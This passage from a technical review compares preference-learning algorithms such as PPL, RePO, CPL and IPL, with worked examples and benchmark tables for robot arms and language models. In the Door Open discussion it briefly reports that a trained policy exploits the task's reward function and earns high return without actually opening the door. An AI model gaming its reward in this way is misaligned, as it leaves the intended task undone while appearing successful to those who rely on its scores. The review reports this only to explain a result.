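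Q^μ is an average over everything μ might do, although Cho and colleagues describe it as the "achieved return under behavior policy". The return μ actually achieved in a recording can differ greatly from that average if μ is erratic and happened to play well.

The repetition gets worse with length. Without discounting, a mistake at the second step counts twice on average, and one at the tenth step ten times. In the corridor from the first section, suppose the dawdler starts ten moves from the exit and by luck walks straight out. Its regrets are 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, which total 45 although it made no mistake. Another agent nearly always walks straight, but slips backwards on its first move and needs twelve steps to leave. Its total regret is about 2, so the model predicts that practically every judge will prefer the slower exit.

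The training algorithms based on this measure use an average of the future divergences over a limited number of steps instead of their full sum. This reduces the repetition but doesn't remove its cause.

A segment's total could instead count every mistake once. It would be the optimal-advantage regret of the recorded steps plus the average loss still to come:

Σ −A*(s,a) + ( V*(end) − V^μ(end) )

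For L on its own this gives 0 + 9 = 9, the same as behaviour-policy regret. For the complete episode of L and the right move it gives 0, the same as optimal advantage. In a deterministic task, the total equals V* at the start minus the sum of the partial return and V^μ at the end. This is close to the model of Assmus and colleagues, with the value of the start state subtracted. A direct method could use this total by subtracting one divergence term at the end of each segment, instead of one at every step as in the current formula.

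### Where the objection still applies

The objection still applies to segments that end before the consequences of their actions appear. The size of the problem is V*(end) − V^μ(end), the loss that μ has yet to incur when the segment ends. It is 9 if the segment ends just before the fork and 0 if it ends just after. Segment length alone doesn't determine this loss. Cho and colleagues cut 64-step segments from 250-step episodes, so a segment usually leaves out most of its episode.

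Even then, the labels reflect this loss only if judges imagine that the agent will continue as it usually does. A judge who thinks the agent will find the right move with probability p values L at 10p and R at 3, and so prefers L when p is above 0.3. The psychological research Kim and colleagues cite doesn't establish how people imagine the agent will continue.

Policy labels don't settle this either, because they record what μ did and not what the judge expected. Suppose that R returns 12, so it is the best action, and that a judge overestimates μ's chance of finding the right move at the fork as one half. The judge values L at 5, so R is ahead by 7. A learner with the correct policy label uses μ's true chance, one in ten, and adds 9 to L, which wrongly ranks L above R by 2. A learner that assumed optimal advantage would have chosen R.

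Judges may also have no way of knowing who acted. Suppose one recording shows the expert taking L, another shows μ taking L, and both stop there. The recordings are identical, but behaviour-policy regret is 0 for the expert's and 9 for μ's, so the model predicts that 99.99% of judges will prefer the expert's. Judges who are not told about the agents can only guess. Likelihood mismatch therefore requires judges to have information about the behaviour policy that the learner lacks. They could have it if they watch an agent for a long time and the dataset keeps only short clips. This is less likely if strangers compare isolated clips from a mixed dataset. The virtual-dog study suggests that even judges who know an agent's history may not use it as the model predicts.

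The original argument is even weaker for language models, because uncertain transitions cause no likelihood mismatch there. Kim and colleagues, including Cho, acknowledge this and defend behaviour-policy regret on psychological grounds. The L/R task has no randomness either, yet a learner that assumes optimal advantage still goes wrong in it when judges expect μ to fail at the fork. The case for the measure therefore depends less on randomness in the environment than on what judges expect the agent to do next.

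## Training with behaviour-policy regret in robot control and language models

Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), the training method that Cho and colleagues built on behaviour-policy regret, needs comparisons whose policy labels give the probabilities that each segment's behaviour policy μ assigned to the recorded actions. The loss is

score of σ = α Σ [ log π(a|s) − D(μ; s,a) ], summed over the steps of σ

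loss = −log logistic( score of σ⁺ − score of σ⁻ )

Here π is the policy being trained, and D(μ; s,a) is the discounted future divergence of μ from π, which comes from the policy deviation theorem. Without D, this is the Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) loss. Cho and colleagues call the D terms contrastive KL regularisation. These terms pull π towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

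The pull towards μ can work against the judge's preference. In the L/R task from the previous section, suppose a judge prefers an episode in which μ takes L and then makes the correct move at the fork, which it does only one time in ten. Suppose also that π currently gives each move there a probability of one half. The log-probability of the recorded move pushes π towards the correct move with a strength of 2, the slope of log p at p = 0.5. The divergence term pushes π towards μ, and so towards the wrong move, with a strength of 1.6. The net push towards the correct move is 0.4, a fifth of what CPL would give.

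### Looking ahead within the segment

Calculating D exactly would mean running each behaviour policy onward from every recorded step, many times over. PPL avoids this by averaging over only the next L steps, without discounting, and by using the rest of the recorded segment as its one sample of what μ would do:

D(μ; s_t,a_t) ≈ (1/L) Σ log( μ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) ), summed over l = 1, …, L

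If L is zero, the term disappears and PPL becomes CPL.

Averaged over many recordings, each log-ratio equals the divergence in that state, but the value from a single recording can be far off. At the fork, the divergence of μ from a 50/50 policy is 0.37, while the estimate is 0.59 if μ made the wrong move and −1.61 if it made the right one. After the right move, the estimate pushes π towards that move with a strength of 2, on top of the 2 from the log-probability, which makes the total push ten times that of the exact loss. The estimated loss therefore credits an agent for what it did in the recording, while the exact loss also penalises it for its usual behaviour.

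When a dataset has no policy labels, Cho and colleagues use deterministic pseudo-labels, which assume each segment came from a policy that takes the recorded actions with probability 1. Every log μ(a|s) is then 0, so only the log-probabilities under π remain.

### What the policy labels change

Collecting the terms of the estimated loss shows how little the labels can do in it. This rearrangement is original analysis, not from Cho and colleagues. Take a segment of three steps with L = 1, and leave out any look-ahead past its end. The score, divided by α, is

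log π(a₀) + 2 log π(a₁) + 2 log π(a₂) − log μ(a₁) − log μ(a₂)

The actions after the first count twice, once for their own step and once as the look-ahead of the step before. For any L, an action with j steps before it in the segment gets the weight

w_j = 1 + min(j, L) / L

and the score becomes

α Σ w_j log π(a_j|s_j) − α Σ (w_j − 1) log μ(a_j|s_j)

Training cannot change the sum with μ, so the policy labels add a fixed number to the gap between the scores for each pair of segments. They affect how hard the loss pushes for that pair, but not which actions it pushes up or down. As in DPO, the push weakens as the gap grows. If the gap is otherwise zero, the strength of the push is 0.5 when the labels add nothing, 0.12 when they add 2 and 0.88 when they subtract 2.

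Labels could still be useful if steadier policies are also more skilled. Recorded actions tend to have a lower probability under an erratic policy than under a steady one, so training pushes more strongly toward the winning segment when it came from the steady policy. But Cho and colleagues added random noise of the same size to the actions of all their robot policies. If a label is just the density of that noise, it depends on how large the noise happened to be, not on the policy's success rate.

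With pseudo-labels there is no fixed number, and PPL is CPL with later steps counted more. In a 64-step segment with L = 10, the first action has a weight of 1, the next 1.1, and the last 54 all have a weight of 2. That is close to running CPL with α doubled. The weight stops at 2 because PPL averages over the look-ahead. An undiscounted sum over all later steps, which is closer to the theorem, would give the last action a weight of 64.

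The argument depends on the estimate from the recorded actions, which the paper's main text and the conference slides by Cho and colleagues use. An appendix to the paper instead gives the score with full divergences. If the program calculated those in full, all of μ's probabilities in a state would enter the gradient, as in the example at the fork.

### The pseudo-label experiment

Cho and colleagues compared PPL with its pseudo-label version on dense labels, averaging over six robot tasks. Pseudo-labels lowered performance slightly when all the data came from policies of similar skill, but greatly when the data mixed skill levels. They conclude that policy labels matter more as the data become more diverse.

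On unmixed data, PPL kept most of its large lead over CPL even with pseudo-labels, which contain no information about the behaviour policy, so knowledge of that policy can't explain that part of the lead. The extra weight on later steps might explain it, and so might the near-doubling of α, since Cho and colleagues gave both methods α = 0.1. Running CPL with α = 0.2 would be an easy way to test the second explanation, but they don't report doing so.

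The drop on mixed data is harder to explain. Under the estimated loss, it has to come from differences in the strength of the pushes, which would mean that the labels do identify more useful pairs. Under the full-divergence loss, it could also come from the pull towards each behaviour policy.

### Robot-arm results

The tasks are the six from MetaWorld that Hejna and colleagues used for CPL. For the new datasets, Cho and colleagues recorded 20,000 episodes of 250 steps from partially trained policies. The homogeneous datasets come from policies that succeed about 50% of the time. The heterogeneous datasets also include episodes from policies that succeed about 20% of the time. Both kinds have dense and sparse versions, as in the CPL experiments.

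The labels came from an expert policy's critic, as in the work of Hejna and colleagues, so they estimate optimal-advantage regret regardless of which policy produced the segment. They fit CPL's preference model better than PPL's and lack the likelihood mismatch that PPL is designed to correct. A win for PPL on these labels is evidence about the algorithm but doesn't show what judges compare.

The table gives success rates in percent for P-IQL, CPL and PPL, in that order. P-IQL is again the competitor that learns a reward first. Each figure is the highest average that four training runs reached.

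| Task | Homogeneous, dense | Homogeneous, sparse | Heterogeneous, dense | Heterogeneous, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 62.0 / 22.7 / 83.5 | 72.4 / 26.5 / 87.2 | 51.2 / 1.2 / 59.7 | 48.0 / 18.0 / 83.8 |
| Button Press | 72.3 / 64.3 / 79.8 | 74.5 / 63.7 / 87.3 | 62.5 / 49.7 / 73.8 | 71.0 / 50.8 / 83.5 |
| Door Open | 47.7 / 29.0 / 39.3 | 58.5 / 28.5 / 49.3 | 32.0 / 17.3 / 25.8 | 44.1 / 18.5 / 34.3 |
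| Drawer Open | 58.0 / 54.0 / 69.2 | 51.4 / 50.1 / 68.5 | 41.8 / 26.0 / 58.5 | 47.5 / 32.1 / 60.8 |
| Plate Slide | 70.5 / 65.5 / 64.7 | 76.3 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 67.0 / 59.2 / 69.8 | 72.0 / 67.3 / 71.2 |
| Sweep Into | 65.8 / 69.8 / 72.8 | 79.0 / 72.9 / 73.9 | 59.3 / 51.2 / 57.3 | 64.3 / 55.5 / 63.3 |
| Average | 62.7 / 50.9 / 68.2 | 68.7 / 51.1 / 71.7 | 52.3 / 34.1 / 57.5 | 57.8 / 40.4 / 66.2 |

PPL had the highest average in every setting, but its lead came from three of the six tasks. On Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open, it beat P-IQL in all four settings, by 7 to 36 points. On Door Open, it trailed P-IQL in all four, by 6 to 10 points. On Plate Slide and Sweep Into, P-IQL was ahead in six of eight comparisons. Some results also varied widely, such as PPL's 59.7% on Bin Picking with heterogeneous dense data, which had a standard deviation of 18.6 points.

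Cho and colleagues note that on Door Open, PPL earned the highest return of any method but opened the door less often. They attribute this to the task's reward function, which a policy can exploit without finishing the task. Since the critic that produced the labels learned from the same reward, a method that follows the labels more closely can be worse at opening doors.

The results don't support every claim made for PPL. P-IQL also did better with sparse labels than with dense ones, by about 6 points on both kinds of data, although Cho and colleagues write that only PPL did. PPL was more robust than P-IQL to mixed skill levels only with sparse labels, where its average fell by 6 points and P-IQL's by 11. With dense labels, both fell by about 10. PPL does have far fewer parameters, about 6.3% as many as P-IQL.

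CPL is a weak baseline here, since simply copying the preferred segments beat it in 21 of the 24 cases. On the datasets that Hejna and colleagues had published, by contrast, PPL and a re-run of CPL were nearly level, at 65.0% and 64.0% with dense labels and 63.1% and 61.9% with sparse ones. The new datasets also differ from the old in ways unrelated to mixing policies. Cho and colleagues kept what happened after the arm succeeded, which Hejna and colleagues had cut. Cho and colleagues also skipped retraining the critic on the recorded episodes, and warn that their labels may be noisier as a result.

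### Learning online

Policy labels take no extra work to obtain when the algorithm collects its own data, because it can record the probabilities it used. Cho and colleagues tested PPL in this setting against PEBBLE, an online method that learns a reward model from comparisons. PPL started from scratch, while PEBBLE began with a phase of exploration without feedback.

Every 1,000 steps, PPL collected new comparisons between 32-step segments. One segment came from the current policy and the other from one of the last 25 policies, chosen at random. PPL sampled three times as many segments from the current policy as it needed and kept those that ranked highest by regret. Cho and colleagues gave PPL as many comparisons on each task as PEBBLE had used in its original experiments.

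The online experiment left out Bin Picking. On the other five tasks, PPL reached success rates comparable to PEBBLE's in one million steps, with 8.8% as many parameters. More comparisons generally helped, and Cho and colleagues found the method quite sensitive to how it chose segments for comparison. They didn't run CPL or the pseudo-label version online, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the policy labels contributed.

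### Regret for language models

Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), by Kim and colleagues, adapts PPL to language models. (ReLU-based Preference Optimization is an unrelated method with the same abbreviation.) RePO scores an answer piece by piece, using log( π / π_ref ) in place of PPL's log π and keeping the same divergence term. To estimate the divergence, it averages over all the remaining text instead of a fixed number of steps. The RePO_det version uses pseudo-labels.

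Kim and colleagues motivate the method with judgments of unfinished reasoning, but their main experiments compare complete answers to the same prompt. On such pairs, behaviour-policy regret differs from partial return and advantage only because RePO scores the answers piece by piece.

Kim and colleagues also argue that with regret, the learner doesn't have to choose β, the function of the state that can change the reward without changing the optimal policy. They argue that with limited data, a large β makes a learner cautious and a small one lets it stray from the data. Methods that maximise reward therefore need a convention for choosing β. Some subtract the average reward of a group of answers, and others give "I don't know" a reward of exactly zero. The argument favours regret over methods that fit a reward, but it gives no reason to prefer RePO to DPO on the data in these experiments,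 because β also cancels in DPO when the comparison is between two complete answers to one prompt.

### More weight on the last tokens

When each token is a step, collecting terms as for PPL gives the weight RePO puts on each token's log-probability in a complete answer. In a four-token answer, the weights are 1, 1.33, 1.83 and 2.83. In a 300-token answer, the first token has a weight of 1, the middle one 1.7, the one ten places from the end 4.4, and the last one 7.3. DPO gives every token a weight of 1. RePO is therefore roughly DPO with a strong emphasis on the end of the answer, where the result usually appears in mathematics.

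Kim and colleagues state on a conference poster that RePO reduces to DPO when the behaviour policy μ matches the model π. The extra term is then zero, but its gradient in the estimated loss is not, because training changes π while the recorded probabilities of μ stay fixed, so the later tokens keep their extra weight.

The fixed numbers from the policy labels matter more here than for robots, because answers differ in length. If π gives the tokens of every answer an average log-probability of −0.3 and α = 1, as in the experiments, then with pseudo-labels a 200-token answer starts training with a score about 30 higher than a 300-token answer. The pair then has almost no effect on training if the shorter answer is preferred, and close to the maximum effect if the longer one is. Policy labels reduce this imbalance, but if the model that wrote the answers gave their tokens an average log-probability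 of −0.2, the shorter answer's score still starts 10 higher.

A model trained with the formula exactly as published would therefore learn at first mainly from pairs in which the longer answer won. The results on AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length, are consistent with this. RePO's raw win rate is 7 points above its corrected rate for the smaller of the two models in the table below and 5 points above for the larger. For DPO the differences are 2 points and 1 point. Kim and colleagues don't report how long the answers were, so this evidence is only suggestive.

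### Results with an AI judge

For the preference experiments, four Qwen models each answered 16,000 prompts. GPT-5-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and each pair consists of the best answer and one of the other three, chosen at random. Kim and colleagues mention "human-annotated preference datasets" in their conference abstract, but an AI judge labelled the data in these experiments. The benchmarks also use AI judges.

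Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Besides DPO, the main competing method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers marked good or bad. Its loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The table lists length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, win rates on Arena-Hard, and the scores that GPT-4.1 gave on MT-Bench, all from Kim and colleagues' project page.

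| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | MT-Bench, 1.7B | AlpacaEval 2, 4B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MT-Bench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 6.00 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 6.79 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 6.92 | 52.3 | 63.9 | 8.22 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 6.88 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 8.09 |
| RePO_det | 35.0 | 26.6 | 6.89 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 8.18 |

RePO beats DPO by a wide margin in every comparison. It beats KTO on AlpacaEval 2 but loses to it on Arena-Hard and, with this judge, on MT-Bench. When GPT-5.1 judged MT-Bench instead, RePO led for the smaller model and RePO_det for the larger, by at most about 0.1 points. KTO has no term for the behaviour policy, so its results weaken the case that RePO outperforms DPO because RePO accounts for that policy.

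These pairs mix answers from four models, the kind of data for which policy labels should help most. The labels raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 3.4 points for the larger, but made almost no difference on Arena-Hard.

### Results in mathematics

The mathematics labels come from a program that checked final answers, so they involve no judgment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution. The paper reports about 63,000 pairs in the appendix and about 69,000 in the main text. Results on these pairs can show that a loss trains a model well, but not whether people judge by regret.

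The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, MATH and Minerva, a harder set that the training data didn't cover.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.7B | MATH, 1.7B | Minerva, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 4B | Minerva, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 61.7 | 48.5 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 61.2 | 19.9 |
| DPO | 77.3 | 53.4 | 16.9 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 27.2 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 54.4 | 17.3 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 25.7 |
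| RePO | 80.5 | 54.5 | 20.6 | 90.6 | 65.5 | 22.4 |
| RePO_det | 80.7 | 54.8 | 25.7 | 91.1 | 65.7 | 23.5 |

On the smaller model, both versions of RePO lead on every benchmark in this table. On the larger model, KTO leads on MATH and Minerva, and DPO beats both versions of RePO on Minerva. RePO_det leads KTO on GSM8K by three problems out of 1,319. Across all five benchmarks and both models, RePO_det beat RePO in seven of ten comparisons. Every solution came from one model, so there were no differences in skill for the policy labels to reflect.

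Those scores come from a single answer per problem. Kim and colleagues also generated answers with some randomness, using five random seeds, and averaged the scores. On these averages, KTO scored highest in seven of the ten comparisons, including GSM8K and MATH for both models. On MATH with the larger model, it scored 66.7%, compared with 63.8% for RePO and 56.3% for DPO.

The tuning was also uneven. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues tuned hyperparameters only for the two versions of RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. They say they did this to isolate the effect of the loss. But different losses need different learning rates, especially since RePO weights its tokens more heavily and uses α = 1 where DPO uses 0.1. Some of DPO's deficit may therefore come from its hyperparameters.

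Llama models split text into tokens differently from Qwen, which makes the recorded probabilities unusable for them, so Kim and colleagues trained only RePO_det on the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

| Method | GSM8K, base model | MATH, base model | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
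| No preference training | 20.0 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 13.5 | 77.6 | 34.6 |
| KTO | 61.6 | 19.5 | 84.6 | 42.8 |
| RePO_det | 62.2 | 21.3 | 80.4 | 46.5 |

RePO_det had the best MATH scores for both. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned model scored slightly lower after RePO_det training than before, while KTO improved its score. On two smaller models, Llama3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, RePO_det matched or beat DPO on most benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues didn't include KTO in that comparison.

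### Solutions with the answer removed

Kim and colleagues expect people to rate an unfinished solution below the same solution completed, because the unfinished one might still go wrong. They argue that RePO builds in this preference, while DPO has to learn it from examples. To test this, they cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 31,500 pairs in which the complete solution is preferred to the shortened one.

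The table shows the percentage solved with and without these extra pairs. It lists DPO's starting score twice because Kim and colleagues report different values for the same model and benchmark in their main comparison and in this experiment.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, main comparison | DPO, this experiment | DPO with extra pairs | RePO | RePO with extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
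| 1.7B, MATH | 53.4 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 4B, MATH | 56.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

RePO's starting scores are the same in both places, so the discrepancy affects only DPO. The appendix doesn't explain it, and its warning that the five-seed results use a different way of generating answers applies to neither column here. The size of DPO's gain from the extra pairs depends on the baseline. Measured from this experiment's own baseline, DPO's GSM8K score rose by 5.2 points on the smaller model and 3.4 on the larger. Measured from the main comparison, it rose by 0.4 and 0.8, about as little as RePO's did. On MATH with the larger model, the gain is smaller from this experiment's baseline (0.8 points) than from the main comparison (7.8).

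The theoretical support is also weak. Kim and colleagues claim in a lemma that an accepted final answer has no more regret than μ incurs on average at an earlier point, if μ is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference policy. The published proof appears to reverse a sign, and a small example contradicts the lemma. Suppose a solution has one real choice followed by a forced final token. The reference policy makes the right choice half the time, and both μ and the optimal policy make it nine times in ten. With α = 1, μ's average regret at the choice is −0.37, because the regularised value includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The forced final token has a regret of 0, which is higher.

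The token weights suggest a simpler reason why the extra pairs might help DPO and not RePO. A complete solution and its shortened copy share every token up to the cut, so in DPO those tokens cancel and the pair trains the model only on the ending. RePO already puts its largest weights on the ending. If that is the explanation, DPO with heavier weights on the last tokens should gain as much as RePO does, without using regret or the behaviour policy.

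## Comparing reward-free preference methods

Three other reward-free methods appeared in 2023, and none of them scores a segment the way DPO, CPL, PPL or RePO does.

Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL) drops the reward model but keeps the partial-return assumption. It trains a Q-function and works out the reward from it:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

In the corridor, stepping forward from three steps out has a Q* of −3 and leads to a state worth −2, so the implied reward is −1. Stepping back has a Q* of −5 and leads to a state worth −4, which also gives −1. IPL adds up the implied rewards in each segment and adjusts the Q-function until the totals fit the labels. It then trains a policy to favour actions with high Q-values.

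Like other methods that assume partial return, IPL can't determine from equal-length segments whether a constant should be added to every reward. Hejna and Sadigh penalise large implied rewards. In the corridor, this has the same effect as normalising the rewards to a mean of zero, so the agent has no incentive to leave.

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), by An, Lee and colleagues, uses no value function. As Cho and colleagues write it, its score for a step is the negative of the average distance between the recorded action and the actions the policy would take. Training moves the policy towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones. An and colleagues designed this score directly and did not derive it from reward, advantage or regret.

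DPPO is nevertheless close to the version of CPL that Hejna and colleagues ran on robot tasks, where the log-probability of an action reduces to minus its squared distance from the policy's action. For a deterministic policy, the main difference between the two scores is that CPL squares the distance and DPPO does not. Suppose the policy's actions differ from one four-step segment by 0.5 at every step, and from another by 1.5 at a single step. The distances total 2 and 1.5, so DPPO scores the second segment higher. The squared distances total 1 and 2.25, so CPL scores the first higher. Hejna and colleagues also took their λ regulariser from DPPO, along with the network that predicts human preferences between whole segments. Because CPL derives its loss from optimal advantage and DPPO derives a similar one without assuming any such measure, good results with either method are weak evidence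 about what judges compare.

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues) introduces Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO). One network compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A policy takes an embedding as an extra input and learns to reproduce the behaviour it describes. OPPO also learns one ideal embedding, which it moves closer to those of preferred recordings and further from those of rejected ones. The policy then uses the ideal embedding as its extra input when it acts. OPPO scores each recording as a whole, so it doesn't have to assume that people add up anything over the steps.

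### What each method assumes and needs

| Method | Score | Measure assumed | Reference policy | Policy labels | Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | α log( π / π_ref ) for the whole answer | Any of the three, since they agree | Yes | No | No |
| CPL | Sum of α log π | Optimal advantage | Optional | No | No |
| PPL | Sum of α ( log π − D ) | Behaviour-policy regret | No | Yes, or pseudo-labels | No |
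| RePO | Sum of α ( log( π / π_ref ) − D ) | Behaviour-policy regret | Yes | Yes, except RePO_det | No |
| IPL | Sum of implied rewards | Partial return | No | No | Yes |
| DPPO | Minus the distance from the recorded actions | None of the three | No | No | No |
| OPPO | Minus the distance from the ideal embedding | None of the three | No | No | No |

A reference policy takes little extra work for a language model, because the fine-tuned model already exists, but for a robot someone has to train one. Hejna and colleagues trained theirs to copy the recorded behaviour when they tested CPL with a KL penalty. Policy labels for old recordings are often impossible to recover. Learning a Q-function, as IPL does, brings back the unstable value estimates that the other methods avoid, although IPL still uses one network fewer than P-IQL, which also fits a reward.

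### The conflict over CPL

CPL beat both P-IQL and imitation in its inventors' tests but lost to both in the 2025 re-run. The table gives average success rates in percent over the same six robot tasks, with positions as input. Imitation means supervised training on only the preferred segments.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and colleagues, dense labels | 51 | 56 | 67 |
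| Cho and colleagues, one skill level, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 |
| Cho and colleagues, one skill level, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed skill, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed skill, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 |

Faulty code is an unlikely cause. Cho and colleagues ran the official CPL program on the original data and came within 3 points of the published average with dense labels and within 6 with sparse ones. Most of the shortfall came from Plate Slide, which was about 15 points lower in both cases, and from Bin Picking with sparse labels. They did not re-run P-IQL or imitation on that data, so they did not check CPL's lead over those methods. Their CPL averages are 8 points above P-IQL's published averages with dense labels but 1 point below with sparse ones.

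Mixed skill levels can't be the main cause either, because CPL also lost to imitation when all the data came from policies of similar skill. Likelihood mismatch therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

Noisier labels may have contributed to CPL's failure in the re-run. Before training the critic that produced their labels, Hejna and colleagues added the weak policies' recordings to its training data, so that its value estimates would be accurate in the states those policies visited. Cho and colleagues skipped this step. Each label compares two segments and depends on four value estimates, one at each end of each segment. Suppose one segment's true regret is lower by 2 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The label is then right 84% of the time, and halving the errors would raise that to 98%. But every method in the re-run learned from the same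 labels, and P-IQL beat imitation in 20 of 24 cases, so the labels contained plenty of usable information. Noise could explain CPL's failure only if CPL is much more sensitive to it than P-IQL is.

The recordings also differ because Cho and colleagues kept the steps after the arm succeeded, which the original program had cut so that they would not dominate the segments. If an arm succeeds at step 100, almost half of the possible 64-step segments begin after the task is done. Two such segments may both show the arm resting at the goal, and their label may then depend on tiny differences in the critic's estimates. Imitation can copy the preferred segment without harm, but CPL also pushes the policy away from the other, which may be just as good.

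The settings changed too, in three ways that could matter:

- Cho and colleagues used network layers of 256 units, half the original width.
- They list no dropout, the random switching-off of units that guards against overfitting, except when reproducing CPL on the old data. Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method. Cho and colleagues also write that they changed only the dataset, so it is unclear which setting CPL had on the new data.
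- They list a fixed spread of about 0.22 for the policy's actions. If their loss uses the full Gaussian formula, it multiplies the squared distance by 10, and the same α = 0.1 has ten times its original effect.

CPL and PPL were run with the same values of α and λ, which had worked for CPL on the old data. PPL with pseudo-labels, which is close to CPL with α doubled, kept most of PPL's lead on data of one skill level. Poor settings for CPL are therefore the most likely single explanation for that lead, though only a new search over CPL's settings on the new data could confirm it. CPL worked well across a range of α and λ in the original experiments, but Hejna and colleagues report that check for only one task, Drawer Open.

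### Which regret the labels measure

Both groups write that they labelled segments by "regret", but their labels estimate optimal-advantage regret, which doesn't depend on the behaviour policy. Cho and colleagues trained their own expert critic but followed the procedure of Hejna and colleagues, which they also cite for their online labels. To label by behaviour-policy regret, they would have needed Q^μ for every policy that produced data. An expert's critic estimates returns under expert play, so it can't provide Q^μ for the other policies. Soft Actor-Critic trains a critic alongside each policy, so the partially trained policies probably had critics that could serve as a starting point. Those critics would need further training, because the experimenters added noise to the actions during recording.

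The labels also lack the kind of error that CPL's theory requires. CPL is supposed to learn the size of each advantage from how often judges disagree, but Hejna and colleagues describe dense labelling as effectively ranking all the segments. In a ranking, a slightly better segment wins its comparison as surely as a far better one. The learned probabilities then depend partly on λ and on when training stops.

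### Why the labels favour a matching method

When experimenters generate preference labels from a critic's estimate of one measure, a method that assumes preferences follow that measure already has the right preference model. Its success then shows only that the algorithm can recover the preferences built into the labels.

The L/R task from the discussion of behaviour-policy regret illustrates the effect. L leads to a fork where the right move gives a reward of 10, and the weak policy μ takes that move one time in ten. R gives a reward of 1, followed by a certain reward of 2 in the first version of the task or 12 in the second. The best action is L in the first version, for a return of 10, and R in the second, for a return of 13. The table below is original analysis. It assumes unlimited labels for every pair of single moves, and a learner that knows how μ acts when the method requires it.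 Each cell gives the learner's return in the first version and then in the second.

| Labels follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes behaviour-policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 10, 13 | 3, 13 | 10, 10 |
| Optimal advantage | 10, 13 | 10, 13 | 10, 10 |
| Behaviour-policy regret | 3, 13 | 3, 13 | 10, 13 |

Every learner earns the maximum in both versions when the labels match its assumption, so an experimenter who used only one kind of label could make any of the three look like a sound choice.

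A learner that assumes partial return also achieves the maximum return when trained on optimal-advantage labels, because it can safely use the advantages as rewards. P-IQL is such a learner, so its results on these labels don't test the partial-return assumption. Hejna and colleagues even expect regret labels to help P-IQL, because the advantage is a very informative reward.

A gap between P-IQL and CPL on those labels must come from something else. P-IQL fits a reward network, then a Q-function and a value function, and errors can enter at each stage. Hejna and colleagues found that the number of training steps for the reward network was crucial to P-IQL's performance. If CPL performs better, that supports skipping those stages in practice, whereas a better result for P-IQL, as in the re-run, shows that they can be worth including. Neither result is evidence for partial return or regret.

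Labels built from partial return create the opposite mismatch. Gong and colleagues, in tests on simulated robots and cars, labeled the segment with the higher total reward as preferred and trained on those labels with a version of CPL's loss. They justify this by noting that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward that leads to the same policy. That is true for an agent that collects the advantage over a whole task, but the labels compare short segments, where total reward and total advantage differ by the change in V* along the segment. In the corridor, two steps forward and two steps back have equal rewards and very different advantages. Frequent, informative rewards reduce this difference but do not remove it.

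### Comparisons by other researchers

Gong and colleagues, whose method PreSa adds a safety constraint to CPL's loss, also ran the most useful independent test with human labels. People compared recordings of simulated cars at an intersection or making a U-turn. For each pair, they said which car did the task better, whether each car was safe, and which they preferred overall. The experimenters collected one type of answer at a time and shuffled the recordings between rounds so that one answer would not influence the next.

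CPL learned from the overall preferences. PreSa and a version of Safe RLHF, which fits separate models of reward and cost, learned from the task preferences and safety labels. People then rated new recordings without knowing which method had produced them. The task scores are relative to PreSa's.

| Method | Task completion | Safe recordings |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 1.00 | 85% |
| CPL | 0.91 | 77% |
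| Safe RLHF | 0.87 | 63% |

PreSa and CPL, which train the policy directly, both did better than Safe RLHF, which models reward and cost. However, CPL and Safe RLHF learned from different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning method. The sample is also small, with ten recordings from each of three training runs on each task. PreSa's lead over CPL in safety amounts to about five recordings out of 60. Gong and colleagues did not include PPL or compare the labels with partial return, advantage or regret.

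The other independent result on CPL is less favourable. In *PAWS*, the 2026 re-run on robot tasks, CPL again scored below P-IQL on average. Its inventors' finding that CPL usually wins hasn't held up well outside their own experiments, and nobody has clearly shown that lead on any data but theirs.

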